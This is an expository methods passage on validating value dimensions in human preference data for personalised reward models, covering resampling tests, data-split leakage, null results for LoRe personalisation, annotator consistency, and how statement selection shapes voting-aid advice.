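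Splitting the items into random halves shows whether there are enough of them to measure a dimension, but a bloated specific factor can do very well on this test. In the earlier example, twelve paraphrases of one question correlate at 0.8 with each other, and twenty distinct items on a broad value correlate at 0.3. If the two groups are unrelated and each half gets six paraphrases and ten distinct items, the eigenvalue in each half is 1 + 5 × 0.8 = 5 for the paraphrases and 1 + 9 × 0.3 = 3.7 for the distinct items, so the repeated question is the first dimension in both halves.

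People's average answers to the two sets of six paraphrases also correlate at 0.96, compared with 0.81 for the two halves of the broad value, so the false dimension appears more stable than the real one. Other splits rarely help, because 99 per cent of them put at least three paraphrases in each half.

Leaving out whole topics is a harder test:

1. Assign every item to a topic by its content, before looking at anyone's answers.
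2. Set aside all the items on one topic.
3. Compute the basis and each person's weights from the other topics.
4. Keep both fixed and predict people's choices on the omitted topic.
5. Compare these predictions with those from the average person's weights and from the weights of a randomly chosen other person.
6. Repeat the procedure for each topic.

The comparisons in step 5 are essential because a basis can predict choices on a new topic by capturing preferences that everyone shares. In the example, setting aside the twelve paraphrases leaves one eigenvalue of 6.7 and nineteen of 0.7, so the false dimension disappears. If the researcher omits some of the distinct items instead, the paraphrases still form a dimension, but people's positions on it don't help predict their answers to the omitted items.

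Near-duplicates can also sit inside a topic or cut across several, as when items in every subject compare bullet points with prose. A researcher can then resample clusters by grouping items that measure nearly the same contrast, drawing two thirds of the groups at random, keeping all the items in those groups and recomputing the dimensions. If the paraphrases form one group and each distinct item is its own group, the paraphrases are missing from a third of the draws. The dimension they produce disappears from those draws, while the broad value has an eigenvalue of at least 4.6 in every draw.

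A researcher resampling items should draw each group of items at most once. The usual bootstrap draws with replacement, which works for people, but an item drawn twice puts two identical columns in the table and creates the kind of duplicate the test is supposed to detect.

A dimension that disappears in these tests may still reflect a real disagreement. Leaving out every item about merit would have removed the merit dimension from Atari and colleagues' data, although other evidence supports that dimension. The tests are better at showing how broad a dimension is than whether the disagreement exists.

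### Keeping prompts out of the training data

The results of prediction tests also depend on how researchers divide the data. All the pairs from a single choice must go in either the training set or the test set, because otherwise a model can score well by memorising which option won. In Eldagla and colleagues' corrected comparison, for example, LoRe correctly predicted 99.5 per cent of its training pairs but only 61 per cent of pairs from conversation turns not used in training.

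Holding out whole turns isn't always enough, because several people may have judged the same prompt. If the training data contain Ben's choice among four responses, a model can learn which response is popular and use that to predict Anna's choice among the same four. This leak would mostly inflate the accuracy of predictions from shared preferences, making any gain from personal preferences harder to detect. The safest rule is to put everyone's judgements of a prompt on the same side of the split. Eldagla and colleagues held out turns instead of prompts on Community Alignment, so some leakage is possible if their annotators had prompts in common.

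Bose and colleagues define two kinds of generalization for LoRe: to new prompts from users in the training data, and to new users who have made only a few choices. Both matter for a product that adapts to its users. But if the new prompts have the same mix of topics as the old ones, a basis can pass both tests and still fail on a topic missing from the training data.

### A search for personal directions

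In the model of Eldagla and colleagues, the common weights $\bar{w}$ give a shared direction, $V\bar{w}$, and a person's deviation $\delta_u$ gives the way she departs from it, $V\delta_u$. Separate penalties keep the two parts from growing too large. Setting every $\delta_u$ to zero after the fit and retesting the model shows how much the personal parts contribute.

The main test used 200 English-language annotators from Community Alignment, with a median of 225 pairs per annotator. With the personal parts included, the model predicted about 67 per cent of held-out choices, three percentage points more than the pretrained reward model it started from. Removing the personal parts changed accuracy by −0.07 ± 0.19 percentage points, so the whole improvement came from the shared direction.

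A penalty that was too strong could have suppressed the personal parts, so the researchers tried nine strengths, including zero, but none produced a gain. Restricting the test to the 141 annotators with at least 200 pairs, or to the 37 with at least 250, produced no gain either.

They also fitted the model to 140 annotators, kept the basis and the shared weights fixed, and estimated a personal deviation for each of the other 60. The pretrained model predicted 63.8 per cent of these 60 annotators' choices.

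| Pairs used to adapt to a new person | Shared direction alone | With personal deviation |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 66.6% | 65.4% |
| 10 | 66.6% | 65.5% |
| 25 | 66.6% | 66.3% |
| 50 | 66.6% | 66.1% |

With only five or ten pairs, the deviation seems to have fitted mostly noise. The shared direction worked as well for new people as for the people whose data produced it.

That direction was also very stable across random seeds, but only after the fit had finished. After 1,500 training steps, the directions from ten seeds had an average cosine similarity of 0.82 and could have been mistaken for several distinct solutions. After 10,000 steps, the average was 0.9999. Across five different splits of the conversation turns, it was 0.865.

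The figure of 0.865 is much higher than the 0.37 between separate groups of annotators, but overlapping training data probably explains most of the gap. If each split used 60 per cent of the turns for training, as in the main test, any two splits shared about 60 per cent of their training data. Suppose the estimated direction is the true one plus noise whose variance is inversely proportional to the amount of data. A cosine of 0.37 between the two groups then implies about 0.82 between overlapping splits, and only 0.54 between two new datasets of full size.

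Each person's total direction had a cosine of 0.865 across splits, the same as the shared direction. But the total directions were nearly identical to the shared one, so this stability isn't evidence of stable personal values. Comparing the deviations $V\delta_u$ alone would test more directly whether individual differences recur across splits.

The shared direction transferred only partly between datasets. On Community Alignment, the direction learned from PRISM predicted 59.8 per cent of held-out choices, compared with 63.6 per cent for the pretrained model and 70.5 per cent, in a separate fit, for the direction learned on Community Alignment itself. The two learned directions had a cosine of only 0.03, but their scores correlated at 0.61. Some of this agreement may reflect general quality, since both directions' scores also correlated with the pretrained model's. People, prompts and responses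 all differ between the datasets, so the test can't show which of these caused the drop in accuracy. It also covers only the direction people share, so it doesn't show whether the axes on which they differ would transfer.

### How strong a personal signal would have to be

A null result is informative only if the method could have found something. In Eldagla and colleagues' simulated population, users disagreed outright on 37 per cent of the distinct pairs of responses. On one split, a single direction for everyone predicted 52 per cent of choices, while each user's own direction predicted 91 per cent. Yet about half of the users' estimated directions most resembled a direction planted for someone else, so good predictions don't guarantee a correct description of an individual.

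They also planted a preference in PRISM's real embeddings. They chose a direction, removed any existing preference along it, and split the users into two groups with opposite planted preferences. With no planted signal, the model predicted 54 per cent of choices. When the signal was half as long as a typical embedding difference, accuracy rose to 83 per cent, with only 15 pairs per user. The method can therefore find a strong personal preference despite the small amount of data per person in PRISM.

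But the planted preference was very strong. If an embedding difference were spread evenly over 4,096 directions, its component along any one of them would be about 1/64 of its length. The weakest planted signal was 32 times that size and was present in every pair. The comparison is rough because real embeddings aren't spread evenly, but testing several weaker signals would show where detection begins to fail.

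The small gain that Movva and colleagues obtained by personalising one formatting preference is compatible with the null result. If shared preferences alone predict 67 per cent of choices and differences in reward are normally distributed, knowing everyone's exact taste for prose or lists would raise accuracy by only about one percentage point. Movva and colleagues estimated one number per person for a feature they had already identified. Eldagla and colleagues had to find the relevant directions among thousands and estimate up to 20 numbers per person, and errors in doing so could easily have cancelled out so small a gain. The two studies also measured success differently, and the measure Movva and colleagues used can improve even when no prediction crosses 50 per cent.

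The null result is therefore good evidence that a linear model can't extract large personal differences from these choices and this embedding, but weak evidence that people want the same things. Eldagla and colleagues also note that they tested only two datasets and one embedding model.

*PRISM-X* (2026) concludes that fine-tuning on PRISM's preference data produces models that people consistently prefer in blind comparisons. This doesn't necessarily contradict the findings above, because a better shared direction could also make a model more popular. To isolate the personal part of the effect, each participant would have to compare a model tuned to their own choices with one tuned to another person's.

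### Consistency within a theme

A value dimension requires each person to take similar positions on related items. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position: RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* that AI researchers often assume this without checking. (RLHF, or reinforcement learning from human feedback, is the standard way of training language models on people's judgements.) People may answer without having an opinion, or form one on the spot from the item's wording.

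One of their tests used PluriHarms, a dataset in which 100 annotators rated the harmfulness of prompts from 0 to 100. Three language models assigned the prompts to 36 themes, such as privacy and self-harm, and the researchers kept only the assignments on which all three agreed. For each annotator with at least five ratings in a theme, they computed

$$\text{inconsistency} = \frac{\text{variance of her ratings within the theme}}{\text{average variance of equally many of her ratings chosen at random}}$$

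A ratio well below 1 means she rated prompts on the same theme more alike than random prompts. A ratio of 1 means the theme made no difference.

The ratios were below 1 on average, so the themes captured some of the variance in people's ratings. However, the baseline in the researchers' statistical model was 0.87, which suggests that grouping by theme removed only about an eighth of the variance in a typical person's ratings. Themes accounted for about half of the variance in the ratio that remained after accounting for personal characteristics, while annotators accounted for about a ninth. Some themes may therefore be much better candidates for a value dimension than others.

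The ratio is an imperfect measure of whether someone has a stable position, because prompts on one theme can differ greatly in severity. Suppose three prompts have average ratings of 20, 50 and 80, and Anna rates them 30, 60 and 90. Her ratio could be close to 1 because her ratings vary a lot, even though she is ten points stricter than average every time. Subtracting each prompt's average rating first, as the factor model does, would reveal this consistency. If people's departures from the average were also no more alike within a theme than across random prompts, the theme would not form a dimension, because a person's view on one privacy prompt would not help predict their view on the next.

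Annotators with below-average ratios, who were the more consistent ones, gave harm ratings 13 points higher than the others, and Ghafouri and colleagues report that filtering out inconsistent annotators reversed the majority verdict on 18.6 per cent of prompts. These results don't prove that the stricter annotators have more genuine values. Someone who rates nearly every harmful prompt close to 100 has little room to vary within a harm theme, so they may look consistent only because of the scale. The verdicts also came from simulated panels of five people. The researchers count 17 reversed verdicts when only the more consistent annotators vote, but also 11 when only the less consistent ones do.

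Repeated items measure noise more directly, provided the context stays the same. In PRISM, one annotator scored the same routine reply to "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100 on different occasions. Ghafouri and colleagues see no plausible preference that would explain such scores. But PRISM's participants saw several responses at once, so part of the variation could come from the alternatives shown alongside the reply.

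Consistent answers don't guarantee that an item measures what researchers intended. Ghafouri and colleagues point out that an annotator who always takes "helpful" to mean "informative" will answer very consistently, but about a different quality from the one another annotator has in mind.

### Half a million sets of statements

Online election guides show how much the choice of items alone can matter. Voters give their views on 30 or more statements, and the guide recommends the party whose positions match best. *Voting Aid Applications and the Effect of Statement Selection* (Walgrave, Nuytemans and Pepermans, 2009) used a survey in which 1,000 Dutch-speaking Belgians answered 50 candidate statements for a guide to the 2007 election. Political scientists had written the statements and balanced them by issue and political direction.

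The actual guide used 36 statements. There are 937 billion ways to choose 36 from 50, so Walgrave and colleagues drew 500,000 sets at random. For each set, they calculated which party the guide would have recommended to each respondent, keeping the respondents, their answers and the parties' positions the same. The share of respondents advised to vote for the Christian democrats and their partner ranged from 5 to 32 per cent, and the share for the liberals and their partner ranged from 0.3 to 23 per cent.

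These ranges describe the most extreme of half a million draws. The two alliances averaged 16 and 7 per cent, each with a standard deviation of about 4 percentage points, so most sets gave less extreme results. Weighting statements by how much attention each party's manifesto gave to the issue increased the average standard deviation across the five main parties and alliances from 4.3 to 5.5 points.

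However, the simulation probably understates how much an entirely new set of statements would change the advice, because two random sets of 36 from a pool of 50 share 26 statements on average. By the standard formula for averages, drawing from a much larger pool of similar statements would make the spread nearly twice as large. Similarly, a dimension that hardly moves in a test that repeatedly keeps most of the items may move more with entirely new ones.

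Walgrave and colleagues also cite a study of two Dutch guides for the 2006 election, in which only 43 per cent of people who used both received the same advice. Those guides may have differed in more than their statements, so the simulation is better evidence about item choice.

*A perfect match?* (2014) found that when the Belgian voting guide included more left–right statements, it matched more left-wing voters with left-wing parties and more right-wing voters with right-wing ones. It also favoured parties with more extreme positions on that axis. The study measured voting advice rather than value dimensions, but the item mix affects both in similar ways.

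### Narrow pools and values that depend on the topic

Resampling can use only items that have already been collected. If no prompt in a pool concerns the treatment of animals, none of the random halves, cluster draws or held-out topics will either, so all the dimensions could be perfectly stable and still miss disagreements about it. Walgrave and colleagues similarly acknowledge that a different pool of 50 statements might have given different results. Testing for omissions requires items from another source, such as people's own descriptions of what they want from an answer.

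When a dimension fails on a held-out topic, the cause is also ambiguous. People's values may depend on the topic, so that someone who defers to experts about medicine doesn't defer to them about raising children. But the dimension may not have been real, the held-out topic may contain no responses that differ on it, or each person may have answered too few items.

Splitting the omitted topic's prompts into two halves can help distinguish these cases. Suppose people's positions correlate at 0.5 between two halves of the medical prompts, and likewise for the parenting prompts, but at only 0.1 between a medical half and a parenting half of the same length. Corrected for noise, the correlation between the topics is 0.1 / 0.5 = 0.2. People have stable positions on each topic, but their positions on one only weakly predict their positions on the other. If the two medical halves don't correlate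 with each other either, the researcher has no evidence that values depend on the topic, and she needs more choices or responses with clearer contrasts before she can tell.
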